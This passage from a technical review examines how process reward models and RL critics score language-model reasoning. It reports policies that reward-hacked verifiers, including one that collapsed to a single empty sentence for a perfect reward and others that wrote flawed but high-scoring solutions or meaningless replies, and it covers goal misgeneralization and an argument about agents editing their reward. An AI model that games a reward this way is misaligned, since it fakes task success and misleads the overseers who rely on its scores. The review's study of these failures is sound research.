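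The table shows the average change in score for the two 7-billion-parameter PRMs, with standard deviations in brackets. Scores range from 0 to 1.

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| More words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Fewer words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| New order within a step | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Question swapped for another | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
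| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
| False assumption added | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
| Question removed | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |

The harmless edits rarely changed a score by 0.1 or more. Both PRMs' scores changed more in response to changed numbers than to a completely different question. Xu and colleagues also found this with a smaller Skywork PRM. Changed numbers contradict particular steps, but each step may still look sound on its own when the question is about another topic.

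The paper's text contradicts these averages on which corruptions each PRM detects. The text says Skywork's PRM reliably penalises swapped questions, with score changes clustering around −0.8, while Qwen's largely misses them, but in the table Qwen's PRM has the larger average drop. With Skywork's mean of −0.20 and standard deviation of 0.25, at most 15% of the changes could be −0.8 or lower, whatever their distribution. A caption also says Qwen's PRM misses false assumptions, yet its average drop for them is 0.78, the same as if 78% of the solutions lost a full point and the rest lost nothing.

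Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the two PRMs have opposite blind spots and suggest combining them. The averages don't support the claim of opposite blind spots, because Qwen's PRM reacted more strongly to all three edits that introduce a conflict or a false assumption. It was also much better at locating errors in ProcessBench. However, Skywork's scores may have started lower and had less room to fall.

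A small drop in score isn't always a mistake, either. The baker solution with the false assumption still reaches the right answer, so a verifier that predicts success should keep its score high, while one that judges steps should lower it. If Skywork's PRM predicts success, as Tiwari and colleagues assume, its drop of 0.15 is weak evidence of a fault. Its drop of only 0.20 for swapped questions is a clearer failure, because the answer is then almost always wrong.

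The researchers also used text optimised to raise scores on wrong solutions. On new problems, this text raised the smaller Skywork PRM's average score from 0.31 to 0.92, but it raised the larger Skywork PRM's average by only 0.06 and lowered the Qwen PRM's by 0.04.

### Training a policy on the score

In the reinforcement-learning experiment, Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general model, on AIME 2024 problems. They used GRPO with a PRM's score as the only reward and tracked accuracy separately.

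With the smaller Skywork PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. The policy learned to write elaborate but flawed solutions. With Qwen's PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with the same sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen's PRM to judge whether steps are correct. The policy's sentence makes no mathematical claim, so it contains no error and deserves a high score on that measure. Taking the lowest step score then discourages the policy from writing anything more, because another step can't raise the minimum:

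$$\min(r_1,\ldots,r_n,r_{n+1})\le\min(r_1,\ldots,r_n)$$

Here r_i is the score of step i. Suppose each real step towards an AIME solution has an independent 80% chance of passing. All the steps of a ten-step solution would pass only 11% of the time, while the empty introduction would always pass. Even a perfect judge of step correctness would reward the collapse, because the reward doesn't measure progress or require an answer.

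A perfect predictor of success would not reward it, because the value of the introductory sentence was a few percent at most.

Skywork's failure is a different kind of error. A solution that has ended with a wrong answer has a value of 0. If the PRM's scores are predictions of success, an average score of 0.8 at 4% accuracy means an average error of at least 0.76. A network trained to predict success can learn which features usually accompany right answers, and the policy can then reproduce those features without solving the problem. Since only the last step's score counted, flawed earlier steps didn't reduce the policy's reward unless they lowered that score.

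This explanation is less certain than the one for Qwen's PRM. Skywork does not state how it labelled the steps, and in its own tests it averages the step scores instead of using only the last step's score.

### Measuring the stylistic part of the gain

Tiwari and colleagues tested whether the policy trained on Skywork's score had learned better reasoning or only a style that the PRM scores highly. They reworded the policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics, then scored them again.

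| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| Policy after training, solutions reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the average by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that:

$$\frac{0.641-0.472}{0.641-0.246}=\frac{0.169}{0.395}\approx 43\%$$

The researchers attribute this 43% to style and the remaining 57% to content. But accuracy stayed near zero during training, so the 57% is unlikely to come mostly from better reasoning. It may come from features that rewording preserves, such as the solution's length, its layout or a confident final answer. The calculation therefore separates the effect of wording from all other effects, and exploiting the verifier could account for much more than 43% of the gain.

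The calculation also assumes that rewording would not have changed the untrained policy's scores. If rewording had lowered them from 0.246 to 0.200, the gain measured on reworded solutions would be 0.272, and only 31% of the original gain would depend on wording. Rewording and scoring the untrained policy's solutions too would show whether the assumption holds.

The drop of 0.169 is about eight times the average drop of 0.02 that rewording caused in the earlier test. The comparison is rough because that test used the larger Skywork PRM and different problems. Still, a verifier whose scores barely change when ordinary solutions are reworded can be sensitive to the wording of solutions that a policy has learned to write for a high score.

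### Fluency and other explanations

Tiwari and colleagues' own results for Qwen's PRM count against their conclusion that current PRMs work mainly as "fluency detectors" rather than verifiers of reasoning. Changing the numbers in a question left the solution just as fluent but lowered Qwen's scores by 0.85. Adding a false assumption, which can also be perfectly fluent, lowered them by 0.78.

The rewording results are evidence against a simple bias towards certain phrases or longer explanations. They don't rule out sensitivity to fluency, because a verifier that rewarded fluency would also score GPT-4o's fluent rewordings highly. Correct but clumsily written solutions would test this better.

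In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested further changes of style on 4,687 mathematics solutions. Adding phrases such as "clearly" lowered the correlation between scores and right answers by only 0.015 for Qwen's PRM and 0.020 for Skywork's. Adding redundant steps raised Qwen's score by more than 10% in 47.6% of solutions. Reordering steps without moving any ahead of a step it depends on raised Skywork's score by more than 10% in 30.2% of solutions.

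These figures depend on the researchers' choice to average the step scores, because the average rises whenever the added steps score above the original average. If three steps average 0.80 and three restatements score 0.98 each, the average rises to 0.89, an increase of 11%. Had they used the lowest step score instead, redundant steps could have raised the result only by changing how the verifier scores the original steps. The 10% threshold is also relative, so a rise from 0.05 to 0.06 counts. The results show sensitivity to a solution's structure, but they don't show that either PRM ignores its logic.

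The flat accuracy in the reinforcement-learning experiment is also weak evidence, because a small policy had little chance of improving on AIME. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used a right-or-wrong reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model about the same size as that policy, on easier problems. Its accuracy rose from 61.4% to 74.2% on MATH-500 but fell from 13.3% to 10.0% on AIME 2024, or by one problem. Even an error-free reward may fail to raise a small model's AIME accuracy. Tiwari and colleagues could have measured the room for improvement by training the same policy on right-or-wrong rewards.

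This limitation doesn't justify the high scores, though. If the policy couldn't improve, accurate predictions of its success would have stayed close to zero throughout training.

Weakness at difficult mathematics could explain much of the Skywork PRM's failure, even if the PRM had no special preference for fluent text. In ProcessBench, the 1.5-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 59.0 on grade-school problems but only about 19 on the two hardest sources. When Skywork used it to choose among 64 solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy on AMC 2023, a set of 40 easier competition problems, was 67.5%, compared with 45.0% for a single attempt. On AIME 2024, the PRM's choices solved three of the 30 problems, while a single attempt solved four. The PRM's scores were useful on the easier problems but of little use on the ones on which Tiwari and colleagues trained their policy.

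Another possible explanation is leniency caused by unbalanced training data, a problem described in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the step labels are positive. On PRMBench, a test of judging individual steps, Qwen's PRM accepted 69.3% of the wrong steps. A verifier this lenient could look like a fluency detector when it just accepts steps too readily. But Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen's PRM on their own data, so the balance of labels in PRM800K can't directly explain its errors.

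The claim about current PRMs in general is also based on only two families of verifier. Both did fail under training, but for different reasons. "Fluency detector" describes the Qwen failure particularly badly, because the policy earned a perfect reward by avoiding reasoning rather than imitating it.

### Taking the minimum instead of the sum

Some remedies keep the verifier and change how its step scores become credit for the policy. Reinforcement learning usually credits a step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. PURE, a method from Cheng and colleagues, replaces the sum with the minimum. Steps up to and including the worst one get credit equal to the worst score, and later steps get none.

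The table applies both rules to an invented response to the baker problem. Cheng and colleagues' PRM can give negative scores.

| Step | Score | Credit with the sum | Credit with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We need the number of rolls per neighbour" | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.6 |
| "First we find the total number of rolls" | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| "4 × 12 = 46 rolls" | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

Training with the sum makes the two planning steps more likely and the calculation less likely. In practice, Cheng and colleagues found that policies learned to plan solutions without calculating anything. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the sum, training collapsed after 25 steps. By step 80, the model's average accuracy had dropped to around 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%.

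With the minimum, training remained stable for more than 200 steps. The next table shows the best saved policy's average accuracy (%) on five mathematics benchmarks, with and without AMC 2023.

| Reward | Five benchmarks | Without AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 39.5 | 37.5 |
| Right or wrong | 48.3 | 45.3 |
| Step scores, minimum | 49.3 | 45.4 |
| Step scores, minimum, plus known answers for 10% of problems | 53.3 | 46.0 |

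Step scores alone did about as well as right-or-wrong rewards, without using known answers during the policy's training. They reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% of the training steps. Adding known answers for 800 of the 8,000 problems gave the highest average, but most of its lead came from nine problems in AMC 2023. With two other base models, this mixture beat right-or-wrong rewards alone by 3.8 and 2.7 points.

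Taking the minimum only delayed the exploitation of step scores. After about 270 steps, the policy trained on step scores alone began to give irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday.", or no reply at all, and the PRM scored these outputs highly. Cheng and colleagues explain that a PRM that reads only the text up to each step can't detect that nothing follows. They suggest that generative verifiers might solve this but did not test any.

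Tiwari and colleagues saw the same failure with Qwen's PRM, where the lowest step score was already the reward. Using the minimum stops a policy from collecting reward by adding easy steps, but the policy can still leave out the hard ones. Cheng and colleagues' larger policy may have lasted longer before failing because its training problems were easier, so real solutions could also earn high scores.

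Known answers kept the mixed reward stable in the main experiment, but not when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores while training Qwen2.5-7B. Some long, repetitive responses still reached the right answer, so they earned the full outcome reward. Once these appeared, the policy learned to repeat itself and training collapsed within five updates.

### Tying step scores to outcomes

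In *PRPO*, Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026) combine the two kinds of reward for every problem. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on step scores alone, its responses became shorter and eventually turned into meaningless strings. They argue that many early steps score below average, so training makes them less likely, and a good later step can't make up for this. They acknowledge that their mathematical argument for this explanation is incomplete.

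PRPO divides each response into segments and gives every token the credit

$$A_t=\frac{r_t-0.5}{0.289}+\left(R-\bar R\right)$$

Here r_t is the PRM's score for the segment that contains token t, R is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and R̄ is the average of R over the group of responses to the same problem. The constants 0.5 and 0.289 are the mean and standard deviation of scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. A right answer raises the credit of every segment in its response and a wrong answer lowers it, unless all responses in the group have the same outcome.

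On MATH-500, PRPO scored 64.4% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 72.0% with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 61.2% and 69.8% for GRPO. Ding and colleagues also ran PURE, which scored 64.2% and 71.4%, so PRPO beat it by only one problem with the smaller model and three with the larger. Results on AIME were mixed.

The method is also sensitive to how responses are split and to its two constants. Ding and colleagues end segments where the policy is most uncertain about the next token. When they split the smaller model's responses into equal parts instead, accuracy on MATH-500 was 29.8%, and with random splits it was 2.4%. When they replaced the two constants with statistics from each batch, accuracy reached 64.0% but was nearly zero from the sixth pass through the training data onward.

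PRPO's formula only partly protects against empty replies. Suppose the policy writes just an introductory sentence and the PRM scores it 1.0, which makes the first term 1.73. If half the group's responses are correct, the second term is −1 and the sentence still gets a credit of 0.73, though a correct solution would get more. If every response fails, R and R̄ are both −1, so the second term is zero and the sentence's credit stays at 1.73.

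That last case would be common on hard problems. A policy that succeeds in 3% of attempts at a problem fails all eight attempts in a group 78% of the time. The right-or-wrong part of PURE's mixed reward also disappears when every attempt fails, because it too compares each response with others to the same problem. Cheng, Ding and their colleagues trained on problems from MATH, which their policies could often solve, so their results don't show that either remedy would have prevented the collapse on AIME.

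### Retraining the verifier

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* changes the verifier instead. Its method, PRISM, trains Qwen's PRM on pairs of possible next steps so that the correct step scores higher than the incorrect one. Some of the incorrect steps are taken from later in the same solution, so they may be true but come too early. On PRMBench, the share of wrong steps that the PRM accepted fell from 69.3% to 47.1%, but the share of correct steps it rejected rose from 4.3% to 12.7%.

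The researchers then used each version of the PRM as the reward for training a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. The policy trained with the retrained PRM scored 42.5% on GSM8K and 15.8% on MATH-500, compared with 31.2% and 14.2% for the policy trained with the original. It scored slightly lower than the other policy on two harder benchmarks, and both scored zero on AIME. The comparison omits the policy's accuracy before GRPO, so it doesn't show whether training with either PRM improved accuracy. Accepting fewer wrong steps wouldn't by itself prevent the collapse to an introductory sentence, because that sentence isn't a wrong step.

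## What a verifier or critic score can say about an objective

"Objective" can mean the intended objective or the training reward. The intended objective is what the designers want, such as a sound solution to the question asked. The training reward is the number the algorithm tries to raise, such as 1 for answering 6 in the baker problem. Tiwari and colleagues' policies earned high rewards from PRMs while solving almost no problems, so their scores were a poor measure of the intended objective even though they were the training reward.

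A policy may also acquire a goal of its own, meaning that it keeps producing some outcome even where that outcome brings no reward. If every answer in the training set were a whole number, a policy might learn to round its answers. Rounding would not lower its reward in training, but it would make the policy get every problem with a fractional answer wrong.

A critic learns to predict the training reward, and a PRM learns to predict its training labels. Using their scores as evidence about the intended objective or the policy's own goal requires further argument.

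### The case for treating a critic as a goal

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Steven Byrnes makes such an argument about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers intend. He considers agents that learn mainly by reinforcement and choose their actions by planning. These agents have to judge a plan before they carry it out and receive any reward, so they rely on their critic. Training keeps the critic close to the reward in familiar situations. In new situations the two can differ, and the agents then follow the critic.

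Byrnes's clearest example is that many people avoid an addictive drug their brain's reward system would score highly, because their learned values count against taking it. The reward can correct the critic after the agent carries out a plan, but that is too late if the plan was to edit the reward function.

*[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?* (2026) goes further and says that a separate critic determines an AI's goals. In its example, a chatbot drafts a reply, predicts the user's reaction, and sends the reply only if the critic scores it highly. A critic trained on human approval would probably favour what the user believes over what is true, because the user's beliefs predict approval better. Anyone who could interpret the critic would know what the chatbot was selecting for.

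This argument works where scores determine what a system does. In language-model reasoning, guided search comes closest to this, because a bias in the scores biases the whole system, though only in the selection among candidates that the policy proposes.

PPO uses its critic differently: the critic helps compute updates during training, and the finished policy writes solutions without it. In both essays, language models are a different case. Byrnes attributes most of their abilities to pretraining on human text, and the other essay notes that they have no separate actor, model and critic. The essays' argument therefore gives little reason to read a PPO critic's scores as the policy's goal.

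### Value depends on ability as well as reward

Even an exact value wouldn't isolate the reward. Written as a sum over the ways a solution might continue, it is

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid s)\,r(s,y)$$

Here π(y | s) is the probability that the policy continues with y, and r(s, y) is the reward for the finished solution. A single score depends on both which solutions are rewarded and how often the policy reaches them, so the two can't be separated from the score alone.

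Suppose policy A reaches the right answer in 20% of attempts after writing "4 × 12 = 48" and in none after writing "4 × 12 = 46". Policy B reaches it in 40% of attempts after writing the correct product. After writing the wrong one, B corrects it half the time and then succeeds at the same 40% rate.

| Policy | Value after "4 × 12 = 48" | Value after "4 × 12 = 46" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0 |
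| B | 0.40 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 |

A perfect value model gives 0.20 to both A's correct step and B's wrong step, even though the two policies have the same reward. Comparing steps from the same state is more informative, since the correct product scores 0.20 higher than the wrong one for each policy. But that comparison still depends on the policy's ability, as in the example of the true remark about two and a half trays. This dependence is also why GPT-5 predicted another policy's success poorly.

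Conversely, different objectives can produce the same values. One reward function might give credit for the answer 6, while another gives credit for it only if the reasoning is valid. If the policy never reaches 6 through invalid steps, both rewards produce the same value at every state it visits. Even if a critic matched the Monte Carlo values perfectly on those states, that wouldn't show how it would score a lucky guess.

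### Errors in a baseline

Whether a critic's mistake changes what the policy learns depends on where the mistake enters the update. A policy-gradient algorithm multiplies the credit for a token a by the gradient of log π_θ(a | s), where θ stands for the policy's weights. Subtracting a baseline b(s) from the credit changes the average update by

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\left[b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right]=b(s)\sum_a\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

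The first equality holds because π∇log π equals ∇π. The second holds because the probabilities always add up to 1, whatever the weights are.

Suppose a policy chooses between two steps with equal probability. One leads to success 80% of the time and the other 30%. A single weight sets the log-odds of choosing the better step, so the weight's update is half the chosen step's credit if the policy chooses the better step and minus half if it chooses the worse one. The table uses each step's average reward.

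| Baseline | Update after the better step | Update after the worse step | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, the true value | +0.125 | +0.125 | +0.125 |
| 0 | +0.40 | −0.15 | +0.125 |
| 2, an impossible value | −0.60 | +0.85 | +0.125 |

With the impossible baseline, the update after the better step points the wrong way, but the average update doesn't change. *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (2016) notes that even a bad value estimate can be useful as a baseline.

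Liang and colleagues show that the result also covers their critic, which takes other labelled attempts at the problem as input. The result holds because this input excludes the attempt being scored. If it included that attempt's outcome, the critic's prediction would depend on the chosen token, and b would have to stay inside the sum.

The proof concerns only the average update, so a very noisy baseline can still do harm in practice.

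### Errors in later predictions

Shan and colleagues argue that critics resist reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward, because a baseline leaves the expected objective unchanged. This is only fully true when λ = 1. At lower settings, PPO also uses the critic's later predictions in place of part of the reward. Collecting the terms of its credit formula makes this visible:

$$\hat A_t=\lambda^{T-t}\,r+(1-\lambda)\sum_{\ell=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{\ell-1}\,\hat V_{t+\ell}-\hat V_t$$

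The last term is the baseline, and errors in it cancel on average. The predictions in the sum are for states after the chosen token, so they depend on that token and their errors don't cancel.

Suppose a critic predicts 0.90 for every state that contains "4 × 12 = 46", where the true value is 0.30. With λ = 0.95, the next prediction has a weight of only 5%, but the wrong product stays in the text, so later predictions are inflated too. After n tokens, their combined weight is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 51% for 14 tokens and 99% for 100. If the critic correctly predicts 0.80 after "4 × 12 = 48", PPO will give more credit to the wrong product than to the right one in the 100-token case.

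The bias need not last. Unlike a fixed PRM, the critic keeps learning from real outcomes, which should correct its predictions for states the policy often visits. The 2016 paper describes how this can fail: a policy optimised for a wrong value function may never explore the states that would expose the error.

### Rewarding scores or changes in scores

A score used as a reward normally becomes part of the objective, errors included. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified an exception in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Their method rewards changes in a score Φ from one state to the next. Without discounting, a solution with T steps earns

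$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. The starting state s₀ is the problem, so Φ(s₀) is the same for every solution. If Φ is set to 0 for every finished solution, the total extra reward is −Φ(s₀) whatever the policy writes. The best policy therefore stays the best however inaccurate Φ is, though the scores can make learning faster or slower.

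Adding up the scores themselves offers no such protection. The table compares a correct three-step solution to the baker problem with a wrong ten-step one. A hypothetical PRM scores every step at 0.9 and the problem alone, before any steps, at 0.7. A correct answer receives a reward of 1.

| Extra reward | Correct, three steps | Wrong, ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Sum of the scores | 3.7 | 9.0 |
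| Changes in score, with finished solutions set to 0 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| Changes in score, with the last score kept | 1.2 | 0.2 |

Summing the scores gives the long wrong solution more than twice the reward of the correct one. Rewarding changes in the score keeps the gap between their rewards at exactly 1 in this example. However, if the last score stays in the total, it becomes part of the objective, and without a reward for right answers it would be the only part that mattered.

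### A policy and critic that fail differently

A policy and a critic can learn different things from the same correct training reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested this with PPO on CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end.

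The critic had also failed to learn the value of the coin. On 950 images from different stages of the game, it predicted much higher values near the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its predictions.

The researchers then made the wall passable. The critic gave its highest values just in front of the wall, so an agent following the critic would have stopped there or come back. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran on through it every time. The policy had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to associate the wall with reward.

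Nothing in PPO makes the policy and the critic agree in such a situation. The policy doesn't use the critic's values when it acts, and training episodes ended at the coin, so neither was trained on the space beyond the wall. The critic's high values at the wall were accurate predictions in training, when reaching the wall meant reaching the coin. Calling the wall the critic's "goal" doesn't explain anything further.

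The experiment used small game-playing networks and shows only that a critic's mistakes can differ from the policy's. A language model's critic often starts as a copy of the policy, so it may share more of the policy's mistakes. The researchers also point out that, conversely, a policy could pursue the wrong goal even though its critic has learned the true values.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that a policy can learn the wrong goal and still come close to the highest average reward. It also proves that this can't happen if training comes close to minimising the worst expected regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward. In grid-world experiments, regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary randomised training, though they didn't always find a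 policy that came close to this minimum.

### Critic values as confidence

The critic's score can be read more modestly as confidence that the answer is right. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with PPO and used the critic's prediction at the final token as that confidence. They tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, where the policy's accuracy was 38.7%.

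The critic scored a random right answer above a random wrong one 88% of the time. Its Brier score, the average squared error against the outcome, was 0.141. Always predicting a 38.7% chance of a right answer would have given 0.237, so the final score contained information about the outcome. Some of that information may have been about problem difficulty, since the test pools answers to different problems.

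The critic's predictions were much less useful in the middle of a solution. Wu and colleagues, who first released this work in December 2025, found that the critic's value dropped when the reasoning model stated a contradiction, started guessing or enumerating, or used up tokens without much progress. The value didn't drop at the earlier error that had caused the contradiction. It rose when the model verified a conclusion, but not at the steps that had established it. They describe the critic as a semantic classifier.

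They attribute this to the critic's target, which is the success of the whole solution rather than the correctness of the current step. That can't be the full explanation, because a serious error usually lowers the chance of success as soon as the policy writes it. The next table illustrates this with invented numbers. After writing "4 × 12 = 46", the policy notices half the time that the remaining 16 rolls don't divide evenly. When it notices, it succeeds 60% of the time, and when it doesn't, it always fails.

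| Point in the solution | True value | Critic that can't detect the wrong product |
|---|---|---|
| Before the product | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| After "4 × 12 = 46" | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| After "this doesn't divide evenly, so something is wrong" | 0.60 | 0.60 |

This critic detects the error only when the policy points it out, so it is reasonable for its prediction to drop at that point. But the true value rises there, because the policy can now try to fix the error. If PPO relied on changes in these predictions, it would fail to penalize the error and would discourage the policy from pointing it out.

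Wu and colleagues' evidence on intermediate steps is preliminary, because they illustrate the pattern with two solutions to AIME problems and give no MC values for comparison. If the policy nearly always caught an error, the true value would hardly drop there, and a flat prediction would be right. The pattern does, however, fit the value flattening that Li and colleagues found by comparing critics with MC values.

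Wu and colleagues also tested the mathematics-trained critic on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. The policy answered only 3.1% correctly. The critic still ranked right answers above wrong ones 73% of the time. But its calibration error, the typical gap between its confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.665, which suggests it typically predicted about a 70% chance of success.

The researchers compared the critic with a version of the policy trained to state its own confidence, and concluded that the critic generalized less well. The critic was less well calibrated than the other model, whose calibration error was 0.459, but slightly better at ranking answers (0.734 against 0.704). When the subject changed, the order of the critic's scores held up much better than their level, so someone using a fixed cut-off would have accepted many wrong answers.

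### Reading expected success from the policy itself

Probes on the policy's own hidden states avoid the problem of the critic being a separate predictor, but the policy may not use the information that the probes detect.

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on activations from just before a model began its answer. For gpt-oss-20B, the probes predicted whether a majority vote among five answers would be right. Their AUROC fell from 0.78 at low reasoning effort to 0.64 at high effort, while the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. A small nonlinear probe reached 0.76 at high effort, so part of the drop came from using a linear probe. Long reasoning also adds many later steps that the model's state before the first word can't determine.

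On competition problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results, the probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83–0.87 with human difficulty, but only 0.40–0.64 with the model's own success rate. The comparison is uneven because gpt-oss-20B's success rates were noisy, with only five attempts per problem. A simple model that used only the words of the question also predicted human difficulty fairly well (0.72–0.74). A probe that seems to measure the policy's expected success may therefore be measuring general features of hard problems.

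Probes often transfer well between mathematics datasets. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a probe trained on GSM8K to predict eventual correctness did almost as well on OlympiadBench as one trained on OlympiadBench itself, and transfer in the other direction was only slightly worse. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) found good transfer between GSM8K and MATH in a reasoning model distilled from R1. The same probes were less well calibrated on the harder AIME, and transfer from logic puzzles to mathematics was unstable.

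Outside mathematics, a probe transferred to a new dataset can tend to score wrong answers above correct ones. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes to recognise correct answers in TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. On HaluEval, a set of true and hallucinated answers, these probes had an AUROC of 0.18–0.47, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99, so the hidden states did encode the distinction, but along a different direction. Training on several datasets improved transfer to others by 23 to 42 percentage points in three instruction-tuned models.

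A probe with an AUROC of 0.99 may not be detecting correctness. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) trained probes that separated three kinds of reasoning perfectly, but task format explained the entire separation. Causal experiments found no link between the probes' directions and how the model reasoned.

### Changing the neurons behind a probe

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a value probe on a model's activations and found that fewer than 1% of the neurons in a layer, which they call "value neurons", were enough for its predictions. They also went beyond prediction by switching neurons off.

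The probe's predictions before the answer began were modestly accurate, with an average AUROC of 0.67 over four models and two benchmarks, compared with 0.62 for question length alone. Switching off the value neurons greatly reduced accuracy. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 75.2% of MATH-500 normally, 74.6% with random neurons switched off, and 20.3% with the value neurons switched off, averaged over four layers.

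The policy needs these neurons, but perhaps not for estimating value. The paper mentions that the selected neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations, and that a probe trained on other attempts might select different ones.

They also found that switching off the neurons in one layer lowered accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks by 16 to 40 points but hardly affected two tests of factual recall. They take this as a sign that the neurons are related to reward, but the difference in answer length could produce the same pattern. If the damage had a 0.3% chance of ruining each token, a 300-token solution would have no ruined tokens only 41% of the time, compared with 98.5% for a five-token factual answer.

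Another probe predicted the change in value after each paragraph. When it chose among four candidate continuations at each point, accuracy on MATH-500 averaged 72.3% over three models, compared with 66.1% for random choices. This is better evidence of useful information about individual steps, because the candidates continue the same text. The value neurons' positions also overlapped across datasets more than expected by chance, but this doesn't show that a probe trained on one dataset predicts success on another.

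### Checks for each reading

Several checks would help to establish what a score represents. Each one addresses a different alternative explanation.

| Check | How to carry it out | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| MC comparison | Sample continuations just before and after a disputed step, from the policy whose value the score is said to predict and from a second policy | A score that judges the text without tracking this policy's chances |
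| Ranking within a problem | Score several next steps from one state, leaving out near ties | A score that reflects only the problem's difficulty |
| Held-out domains | Leave out a whole subject, fix any cut-off beforehand, and report ranking and calibration separately | A score that depends on features of the training subjects |
| Edits | Insert an early error without announcing it, or announce a contradiction in a sound solution, and compare changes in score with changes in MC value | A score that responds mainly to words about errors |
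| Interventions | Change an internal feature and compare the effect with changes to other features of similar activation strength | A feature that predicts success but has no specific role in the policy's choices |

Passing the first four tests would support reading a score as a prediction of success, or as a judgment of correctness if the reference were expert step labels instead of Monte Carlo values. To support a claim about the intended objective, we would also need people to judge the reasoning in cases where the training reward is wrong, such as lucky guesses.

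To test a claim about the policy's own goal, researchers need to observe what the policy does when pursuing that goal and earning the reward require different actions, as they did when the coin was moved in CoinRun. If researchers suspect that a policy prefers whole numbers, they could give it problems with fractional answers. They would first have to show that it can calculate with fractions, since otherwise its wrong answers might only reflect a lack of ability.
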